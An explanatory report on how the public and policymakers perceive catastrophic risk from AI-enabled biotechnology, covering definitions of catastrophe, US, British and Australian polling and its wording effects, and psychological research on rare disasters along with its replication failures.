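# How the Public and Policymakers Perceive Catastrophic Risk from AI-Enabled Biotechnology

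## What is the threat, and in what sense is it abstract?

AI-enabled biotechnology is biological research or engineering in which artificial intelligence (AI) supplies knowledge, designs or laboratory planning. Much of it serves medicine. AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the open database of those shapes as a triumph that speeds the search for drugs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

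The same understanding of living things could also be used to do harm. Many specialists fear that AI could help a person, a group or a state cause a pandemic far worse than any on record. Nobody has done so, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. Even the warnings tend to begin with the benefits. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, opens with new vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks before turning to weapons. It was signed by scientists, former officials and staff of AI and DNA-synthesis companies. A newcomer is also likely to hear about the technology first as a source of cures and only later, if at all, as a danger.

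### Two routes to a greater biological risk

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes between two kinds of AI tool, and most writers now use this distinction. The first kind is general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, software trained on vast amounts of text. These chatbots could widen access to existing knowledge. Scattered facts are of little use to a person who does not know which questions to ask. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can gather material from many sources, explain it at the reader's level and raise points the reader had not thought of.

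Specialists use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they had before, such as internet search. A chatbot that repeats what anyone could find in an afternoon therefore adds little danger. The need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, also limits uplift. Sandbrink expected chatbots to remain largely unable to teach manual laboratory skills. He was less confident that this would hold for the small unwritten adjustments that an experienced scientist could explain if asked.

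The other route is through biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. A beginner can do little with one unaided, but an expert can use it to attempt things that nobody could do before. These tools therefore increase the maximum possible harm, while chatbots reduce the expertise needed to cause harm. Sandbrink thought design tools might eventually make it possible to create pathogens much worse than any found in nature, including some that could threaten humanity's existence, though he called the risks he described largely speculative.

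Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used one family of AI design tools to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. This is a real advance, but it is easy to misread. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's shape, designing a working gene, writing a whole genome, and producing an organism with dangerous properties as separate achievements, and success at one does not imply success at the next. A sequence can also be entirely new without being harmful.

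The two routes can combine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes chat interfaces that let inexpert users operate specialised biological software in ordinary language, but notes that little research exists on how much easier this makes misuse. Sandbrink's reasoning shows why the combination worries people more than either part. Chatbots alone would give more people the capabilities that exist today, and design tools alone would give a few experts greater ones, but together they could give many people those greater capabilities. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats easier access as the most immediate danger and AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest in the long term.

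The threat also depends on who is using the AI. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor gains mainly information and help with problems, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills to put the same information to practical use. A state gains less relative to its existing capabilities, which are already high, but a modest improvement may matter more when specialists and advanced laboratories are already in place.

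Experts disagree about the size of the risk, partly because they study different tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts the US National Academies, which judged that design tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, with the think tank RAND, which warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology.

### Three outcomes under one word

People use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes, and a good deal of confusion about public opinion and policy starts there.

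The smallest threat is an attack with many casualties. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition covers an AI model's help in creating or releasing a biological weapon but excludes risks from information that is already public. An incident that barely met the casualty threshold would be terrible for one town but would not noticeably change world mortality figures.

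*Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) reserves the term "global catastrophic biological risk" for events that could severely damage human civilization and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. COVID-19 does not qualify by that standard. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization figure of around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, whereas *No Place to Hide* describes tens to hundreds of millions of deaths or more, along with collapsing health systems and broken supply chains. *Climate Endgame* uses the loss of 10% of the world's population as one marker, though it describes its thresholds as partly arbitrary. That would be about 800 million deaths today, more than fifty times the COVID-19 figure. Someone who takes COVID-19 as the worst case is therefore picturing an event well below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

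An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A disease that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Scholars do not always distinguish existential risk from global catastrophic risk. *The existential risk space of climate change* observes that the first can be either a subset of the second or a synonym for it. In US federal law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in extinction and defines global catastrophic risk separately and more broadly.

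Officials who write rules for AI usually mean the smallest of these outcomes. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, sets its threshold at harm to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. The federal categories are used mostly in emergency planning. Companies usually mean somewhat larger outcomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three leading developers' thresholds. The lower thresholds concern help for people with modest skills or resources, and do not specify a death toll. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, which would be a global catastrophe. None of the developers' wording mentions extinction.

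Pollsters do not share a definition of catastrophic risk. Some ask about the existential outcome, the end of the human race. Others ask whether AI might help someone make a biological weapon and leave respondents to imagine the scale. A legislator, a company and a survey respondent can therefore all call the risk "catastrophic" while imagining events that differ in size by a factor of more than ten million.

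### What makes the danger abstract

The threat is abstract in the sense that it is hard to grasp, not that it is unreal or unlikely. Five features make it so: no such catastrophe has happened before, its mechanism is invisible and technical, the harm is a probability, the victims and the date are unknown, and the people who know most about it cannot disclose the details. Floods and nuclear explosions have some of these features, but neither has all five.

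The threat is abstract partly because there is no past case of a pandemic that AI helped to cause. River towns have records and memories of earlier floods, and for nuclear explosions there are Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The nearest precedents for an AI-assisted pandemic are ambiguous. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, attempted several large-scale biological attacks in the 1990s, and all of them failed. One interpretation is that such weapons are very hard to make. Sandbrink argued that the cult failed partly because it lacked understanding and troubleshooting of the kind an AI assistant might supply, though he acknowledged other reasons too. The historical record isn't enough to settle which interpretation is right, because no such assistant was available in the 1990s.

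The mechanism behind this threat is technical and invisible. Anyone can see floodwater rise, and although few people understand nuclear fission, a bomb is an object, its factories are large, and everybody knows what a blast does. An AI model is a computer file that people can copy across borders in moments, and nobody can tell from the file what it could help somebody do. The Federation of American Scientists calls the weapon potential of an algorithm "intangible and hard to quantify", in contrast to that of traditional weapons. The pathogen is also too small to see. The activity doesn't look sinister from outside either, because a vaccine scientist and a person planning an attack may put similar questions to the same software.

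**Harm as a probability.** Anterola and colleagues express biological risk as a product:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm if it does. An attacker must complete several stages, so P is the product of the chances of completing each stage once the earlier ones are done. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot has three stages with chances of 50%, 10% and 10%. Its overall chance of success is one in 200. If AI makes the first stage certain, that chance doubles to one in 100. If AI instead raises one of the 10% stages to 50%, the chance rises fivefold to one in 40. So a startling display of AI knowledge may add little danger, while modest help with a hard stage adds a lot, and an onlooker can't easily tell which has occurred.

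Flood risk is also a probability, but hydrologists estimate the chance of a one-in-a-hundred-year flood from decades of measurements. The chance of a nuclear war is much harder to estimate, though the harm from a single explosion can be estimated from physics and historical records. In biology, both the probability and the harm are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers on N or H because the evidence is too thin, and Yassif and colleagues call the upper limit of damage from an engineered pathogen unknown.

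**Unknown victims and timing.** A disease that spreads between people could harm anyone, so no one can tell in advance who the victims will be. By contrast, a flood map shows which streets will go under, and some cities are obvious targets in a nuclear war. The timing is also unclear. The wet season comes every year, but the NTI statement says that the worst kind of misuse could become feasible "within the next few years" without adequate safeguards, and adds that the timeline is uncertain. Nobody would mistake a nuclear explosion for a natural event, but the cause of a pandemic may be unclear even after it begins. Yassif and colleagues point out that existing international bodies are poorly equipped to establish whether an outbreak of unclear origin was natural, accidental or deliberate. A government could fight such a pandemic for months without knowing that anyone had caused it, let alone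 that AI had helped.

Experts often cannot safely publish the details that would best convince people that AI can help make a biological weapon, because a full demonstration would also be a set of instructions. Such details are information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Other threats are easier to demonstrate safely. A flood agency can publish everything it knows, down to the depth of water expected in a given street, and the public is safer for it. Nuclear states kept their bomb designs secret but filmed their tests, and the films convinced people without teaching anyone to build a weapon.

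According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scientists who study how AI could assist weapons development, or who publish their results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. They therefore often measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and readers must judge how close the resemblance is. Developers release their test results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them, and much of what governments know is classified.

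A legislator who asks for proof may therefore receive only a conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence is being withheld or doesn't exist, which puts honest experts in an awkward position and helps anyone who wants to exaggerate. At a round table of over 50 specialists that the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington in June 2025, several participants proposed publishing general findings and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. Some officials could then examine the evidence, but the public would still have to trust the experts.

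## How worried is the public when pollsters ask?

Pollsters ask the public about AI, although few people will ever see the restricted evidence. In the United States, where most of the polls below took place, clear majorities say AI worries them. It is much harder to tell whether they worry about AI and biology in particular, because hardly any pollsters have asked.

### AI in general

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 62% of US voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that the 2023 poll surveyed 4,415 adults online. These results don't establish a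 trend, because the wording changed between the 2023 and 2026 polls and the 2026 figure covers voters rather than all adults.

Still, it is odd that the figure has stayed so steady. In May 2023, ChatGPT had been out for less than six months. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), by September 2026 current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI in general did change over those years, improving for two years and then cooling in 2026. Perhaps many people formed a belief early on, from films as much as from news, and later events did little to change it. If so, the 62% is a poor guide to how the public judges the latest evidence.

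The answers also depend heavily on the word "could", because people who see a moderate risk and people who are sure of doom would both answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Public First, a research firm in London, offered a scale instead when it questioned 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Those shares add up to 63%, almost exactly the Reuters/Ipsos figure, but only 37% rated the risk as significant or worse.

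Other pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought it was, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for "too fast", from a survey in February. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as undecided. Even so, the "too fast" share was almost the same in both polls, which suggests that those people hold a real opinion and aren't just picking an answer because they have to.

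Neither question mentions catastrophe, so the answers don't show what people have in mind. For its report, the Associated Press interviewed a truck driver who put job losses first, including his own, and a teacher who talked about protecting children. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) shows the same mix of concerns among 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025: 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% said it would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control.

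A question that offers a middle answer produces much less alarm. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), University of Pennsylvania researchers asked 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 what effect AI would have on the country over the next ten years. Only 39% expected a negative effect, while 35% expected equal amounts of good and bad and 18% expected a positive effect. So most Americans will say that AI could endanger humanity, yet most do not predict that it will be bad for the United States overall. These answers are compatible, because people can think a disaster is possible without expecting it to happen.

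### Questions that mention biology

The polling firm Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 US adults online on 6–11 September 2025 for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. It asked whether they believed AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving the examples of "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users" (Bullfinch Group, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

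That single question covers four kinds of weapon and a common crime. A respondent who had read about a blackmail case but never thought about disease would have answered yes. Anyone who believes AI could help make a biological weapon should also have answered yes, so 63% is probably close to the upper limit for the share of people who believe this, allowing for some of the unsure. The share could be far lower, and the results don't show whether it is.

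Agreement tends to be very high when questions are very broad. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. It is easy to say yes to this question because an "attack" could be anything from a hacked power station to a plague.

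A survey by Seismic, an organisation that studies public attitudes to AI, seems to point the other way. In June 2025 Seismic asked 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland how AI would affect different areas of life over the next five years. They expected AI to help most with "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", the area where many specialists fear it could do the most harm. People with high incomes were even more optimistic.

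### Two meanings of "biosecurity"

Weapons specialists use "biosecurity" to mean keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would misuse them. Someone who lived through COVID-19 but has never worked in the field may well take "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" to mean vaccines, hospitals and early warning of the next outbreak, partly because prevention is a good thing and the phrase does not refer to an attacker.

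Other surveys suggest that answers depend heavily on whether people read a question as being about science and medicine or about security. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57% to 16%. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 US adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025, asked what effect AI had already had. On healthcare and medicine, 43% called the effect positive and 23% negative. On international peace and security, 14% called it positive and 36% negative. In the Gallup survey that Semafor reported, six in ten expected AI to improve scientific research, but 37% expected it to improve national security.

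People will therefore tend to be hopeful if they think of biosecurity as part of medicine and gloomy if they think of it as part of defence. Seismic's respondents expected AI to help healthcare about as much as biosecurity, which would make sense if many of them saw the two as much the same thing. This is only an inference, since the result doesn't show what each person had in mind.

Another possibility is that respondents haven't misunderstood anything. Seismic asked about the overall effect, and a well-informed person who expects AI to bring many better vaccines and a small chance of a terrible attack could reasonably answer that the effect will probably be positive. Hope about AI and pandemics is therefore not evidence that people have considered the danger and dismissed it.

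### Worry and salience

People can tell a pollster that they are worried about something they rarely think about. Researchers use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks among the things people are already thinking about. For example, most people would say they were worried about a gas leak in their street if a caller raised the possibility, but few would have been thinking about gas before the call.

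Polls can find different levels of worry depending on whether they name a danger or let people name their own. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey that did both. Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults on 20–28 January 2026 for the campaign, which wants stronger AI safety rules. When asked to describe the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% of respondents mentioned jobs, 15% misinformation, 15% privacy and 10% a loss of control over AI. When the pollster named the risk of AI becoming conscious and "surpassing our ability to control it", 68% said they were concerned.

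The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the unprompted question asked for the single biggest risk and a person can be concerned about several. But when the pollster listed 17 concerns, between 66% and 84% of people said they were concerned about each one. More Australians were concerned about students cheating on assessments (72%) than about AI escaping human control. It is easy to say one is concerned, so a high figure on such a list means little unless it is compared with the figures for the other items.

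Differences in how much people worry about each risk are clearer when they have to choose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that US voters leaned towards the economy when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. The Australian survey also asked people how important ten issues were to them personally. AI ranked eighth, and genetic engineering, the closest issue on the list to biotechnology, ranked last, though 54% still called it very or moderately important.

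Bioterrorism seems to rank in the middle of the public's worries even when nobody mentions AI. In a poll of 800 registered US voters on 18–23 March 2026, 29% were extremely concerned about a biological attack, compared with 37% for terrorism, 35% for nuclear weapons and 34% for cyberattacks. All four ranked above Russia, China, border security and gang violence (Lucas, 2026, *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*). The poll's sponsor, Defend Forgotten America, campaigns for more protection for rural areas. The US was also in a conflict with Iran at the time, so fear of terrorism may have been unusually high. The poll does at least show that many voters take bioterrorism seriously when a pollster names it.

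### How the question shapes the answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and it inflates measured worry when "yes" is the worried answer, as it was in the Bullfinch poll. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the same people also agree with opposing statements.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. When asked about AI as capable as a human expert, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, and 64% said the chance of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. Since those shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of the sample must have accepted both reasons.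 The two answers are compatible, because a decision can have good arguments on each side, but a sponsor could make the same public look either keen or frightened by publishing only one of the figures.

The firm then asked about superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Two-thirds called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of that 23% probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad, since it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans consider extinction irrelevant. Such errors are common when a question contains a hidden "not", and they make the worried share look smaller, which is the opposite of agreement bias's effect.

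Sponsors also choose what people read before answering. Bryson Gillette's respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. According to the description, such AI might follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", supporters expected enormous benefits, and "critics warn of extreme risks". This is fairly balanced for campaign polling, but people who have just read it are no longer typical of the public, most of whom have not read anything like it that day.

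The Bullfinch poll has a plainer example in its question about who should bear the cost when AI does harm. Given two options, 59% chose letting people hurt by faulty AI advice hold companies liable, and 20% chose having Congress shield companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Only the second option mentioned weapons. A sponsor who wanted the opposite result could have moved the example to the first, so the 59% is weak evidence of how seriously people take the weapons.

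The wording effects don't mean the worry is fake. AP-NORC and Pew, neither of which was campaigning for anything, got closely matching results seven months apart. But because wording affects the answers, the percentage from a single question can't be read as the amount of worry that exists.

### Pandemics and AI as causes of extinction

Pandemics and AI have appeared separately in surveys about what might end humanity. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults online between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Without being given suggested answers, each person listed three things that seemed "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The researchers sorted the answers into categories and weighted them to match the population.

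YouGov asks people to pick from a fixed list up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction". Its US survey of August 2025 produced the most recent of the three results below. Elsey and Moss quote YouGov's 2023 British figures for comparison.

| Cause | Britain, 2024, own words (Elsey and Moss) | Britain, 2023, from a list (YouGov) | United States, 2025, from a list (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
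| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Pandemics come third in every column, and AI comes well behind them. In 2023, as many Britons chose the death of the bees as chose AI. When YouGov let Americans name up to three threats, only 16% chose AI, though in the same month roughly six in ten Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could put humankind's future at risk. Most people who say that AI could endanger humanity evidently think that other things are more likely to wipe it out.

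The pandemic and climate figures are higher in the first column partly because nearly everyone there gave three answers, whereas people choosing from YouGov's list averaged about two. But AI was almost twice as common when it appeared on the list. Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but worry that naming it will make them look silly. Either effect would probably be stronger for an AI-assisted pandemic, which is a more obscure idea than AI turning on humanity.

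Combining the two rows would not measure concern about AI-enabled biotechnology. YouGov's list has "a pandemic", with no cause given, and "robots / artificial intelligence", so a person who picked both may have been thinking of COVID-19 and killer robots from a film. Elsey and Moss had a separate category for man-made pandemics, which covered people who mentioned laboratory experiments or bioterrorism, but they had none for diseases made with the help of AI.

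The two fears are concentrated in somewhat different groups. In YouGov's US sample, 35% of Democrats chose a pandemic, compared with 19% of Republicans. For AI, the figures were 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, a gap small enough to be chance. These figures are not enough to predict how Americans would react to a threat that combined the two.

Rankings like these also don't show how likely people think each disaster is. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier survey by their organisation in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Because both questions ask only about extinction, a person who expected an engineered disease to kill hundreds of millions would have no reason to name it.

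### What pollsters have not asked

Very few polls ask about AI and biology in the same question. Bullfinch and Seismic did, but Bullfinch grouped biological weapons with other dangers and Seismic asked about prevention, so neither result isolates the fear that AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Newer surveys by the Australian pollster, Bryson Gillette and Annenberg covered 17 concerns, 12 risks and 13 areas respectively, but none of these 42 items mentions biological weapons or an engineered disease. The closest is the Australian item on AI weapon systems, which concerned 77% of people, many of whom were probably thinking of drones.

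Even less is known outside the United States and Europe. The Australian survey is useful on AI but has almost nothing on biology. Ipsos has asked people in 32 countries how they feel about AI in general. People in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous, according to a summary on the Social Science Research Council's website. Often the same people are both excited and nervous. It is unclear whether people in the more hopeful countries are also less afraid of AI-assisted disease, which matters because an outbreak could begin in any of those countries.

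Pollsters could run a cheap experiment to measure how much AI adds to people's fear of a pandemic. They would ask a random half of a sample how worried they are about a pandemic, ask the other half about a pandemic that somebody caused with the help of AI, and compare the answers. An open-ended question at the start of the same survey would show how many people think of this risk without being prompted.

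## Why is the danger hard to picture?

Most Americans agree, when a pollster asks, that AI might endanger humanity, but few raise the subject themselves. Psychologists have several explanations for why people rarely think about a danger like this, but nearly all come from studies of other things, such as gambles, common causes of death and requests for funding. Some of the best-known findings have also replicated poorly in other laboratories.

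*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) combines several of these ideas into an argument about rare disasters. In the "tragedy of the commons", each person has a reason to overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery. Societies can learn to prevent this because people see the catch shrink year after year, but they can't learn this way from rare catastrophes. Wiener adds that people grow numb to very large numbers of deaths, and that the usual deterrents are too weak for disasters on this scale. The public often worries more than experts do about risks that have been in the news, but he expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes.

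### Examples that come to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, they asked people whether certain letters, including R, appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. As Yudkowsky (2008) recounts, most people said R was more common in first place because words that begin with R are easier to think of, although it is more common in third.

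In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. People greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes such as tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimated deaths from common causes such as diabetes, which mostly do not.

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit known as the availability heuristic. Nobody can recall a pandemic that AI helped to cause, so the heuristic should lead people to think one unlikely. According to OECD conference slides, the worst catastrophes may happen only once, in which case the public would get no warning from a smaller crisis first.

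But people can recall things that never happened. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the judge Richard Posner's work on catastrophes, points out that disaster films have already made many of these events vivid, and that people struggle with the probability instead. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can therefore lead to excessive precaution as well as neglect. This makes it an awkward explanation for attitudes to AI and disease, because COVID-19 and films about rogue machines are both easy to recall, but neither is an example of a person using AI to make a pathogen. Unless researchers decide in advance which memories count, they can use the heuristic to explain alarm and indifference equally well.

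The evidence that people judge risks by how easily they recall examples is mixed. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people to estimate letter frequencies in German and found that the estimates did not follow the pattern that ease of recall would produce. The findings on causes of death have held up better. In 2012, Thorsten Pachur and colleagues compared several explanations of how students judged such risks, and the best predictor was how many cases the students could recall among people they knew. Cases they knew only from the media made little difference. If this is true more widely, films and headlines shape these judgments less than people tend to assume, and almost everyone would be judging the risk of engineered diseases without knowing anyone who has had one.

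### Learning from quiet years

Hertwig and three colleagues reported a related effect in 2004. They gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others had to learn them from sample outcomes, which they drew by pressing two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, as many times as they liked before choosing. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. About two-thirds of the students who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with just over a quarter of those who sampled.

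The students who sampled typically stopped after about 15 presses, or seven or eight per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. Many students therefore chose the gamble without ever seeing the large loss, and others had seen it less often than its true frequency. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that the difference between reading and sampling was robust, and that small samples were its main cause.

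Real catastrophes happen far less often than one time in ten. Experts in one survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3%, or about 1.5% with certain advances in AI. At a constant 1.5% a year, someone who watches for 30 years, roughly a working career, has a 64% chance (0.985³⁰) of never seeing such an epidemic. At 0.3%, the chance is 91% (0.997³⁰). In both cases the person will most likely never see one, even though one risk is five times the other.

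The quiet years are very weak evidence for the lower rate. A person who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely should, after 30 years without a disaster, put the chance of the lower rate at 59%. Odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take almost 250 quiet years. Over the next 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 36% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower.

AI makes the danger harder to picture because it may change the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If that chance rose from 0.3% to 1.5% this year, everything people remember would have happened under the old rate, so they couldn't use it to estimate the new one. Extinction is an extreme case of this problem. Nathan and Hyams (2021) note in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* that anyone who estimates probabilities by counting past cases will give too little weight to outcomes in which humanity no longer exists.

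Lichtenstein's participants overestimated rare causes of death, while Hertwig's samplers gave rare losses too little weight, because the two groups learned about them differently. Most Americans have heard plenty about tornadoes without ever being in one, whereas the students pressing Hertwig's buttons knew only the outcomes they had seen. A legislator who reads that a pandemic has a 1.5% yearly chance is more like the students who read the odds, and might even give the figure too much weight. After 20 years without a pandemic, the same legislator may be closer to the samplers. Ryan Jessup and colleagues found in 2008 that when people repeatedly made the same choices and saw the results, they came to give rare outcomes too little weight, even with the stated odds in front of them. It seems plausible that a single warning loses its influence in the same way over decades, but no one has shown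 this.

### Psychological distance

Psychological distance comes up often in discussions of remote risks. In an influential 2010 review, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argued that people think more abstractly about events that feel far away in time or place, that would happen to people unlike themselves, or that seem unlikely. In a 1998 experiment, they had asked people to imagine everyday activities in either the near or the distant future. For each activity, people chose between a description of how it is done and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined the distant future chose more "why" descriptions.

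An AI-assisted pandemic feels remote in all four ways. Nobody knows when or where it would start, the first victims would probably be strangers, and most people think it unlikely. According to the theory, people would therefore picture "misuse of technology" in general rather than closed schools and full hospitals. Many writers would like this explanation to be true because it fits the complaint that the danger feels abstract.

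The evidence for it is poor. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested each kind of distance on a total of 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the 1998 experiment, distance in time had an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the "distant" group would answer more abstractly than a random person from the "near" group about 74% of the time. In the new test, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

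The effects of geographic distance (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect (−0.27), but this disappeared when the researchers controlled for some answers sounding nicer than others.

Other replications have had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to reproduce the finding that people think more abstractly about unlikely events, using 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the original experiments. For *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a SIPS conference presentation, researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate.

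Supporters of the theory replied to the 2026 test in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They complained of inattentive participants, participants not answering in their first language, translations that changed the meaning of the questions, and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of distance in time. Some of these complaints may be fair, since careless answers would hide a real effect. But they concern one project, and the audit's 19 failures came from another. At most, there is some reason to think that distance in time matters a little. There is hardly any reason to think that unlikelihood does, though it is probably the kind of distance most relevant to catastrophes.

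These failures concern whether distance makes thoughts abstract. They don't show that people care about a remote danger as much as a near one, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately did not test effects on behaviour. A person may well ignore a distant threat because they have rent to pay this week. "Psychological distance" still fairly describes how remote a danger feels, but writers should be wary of using it to explain why people find AI-enabled biotechnology hard to imagine.

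### Large numbers and fast growth

People's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a catastrophe that kills 800 million people may not seem 100 times worse than one that kills 8 million. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People were therefore judging partly by the share of those at risk who would be saved, and a life seemed to count for less when more people were in danger.

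Concern seems to rise with the number of victims, but more slowly than the number does. Researchers have also made stronger claims, such as that people will give more to help one named child than to help an anonymous group, but Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated a famous experiment on this with a much larger sample. The slower rise in concern may not hold for a global catastrophe. If people pay attention to the share of a population that dies, a disease that could kill a large part of humanity should stand out.

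In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among a random half who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5%. The comparison evidently made people take more account of the scale, although the world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city.

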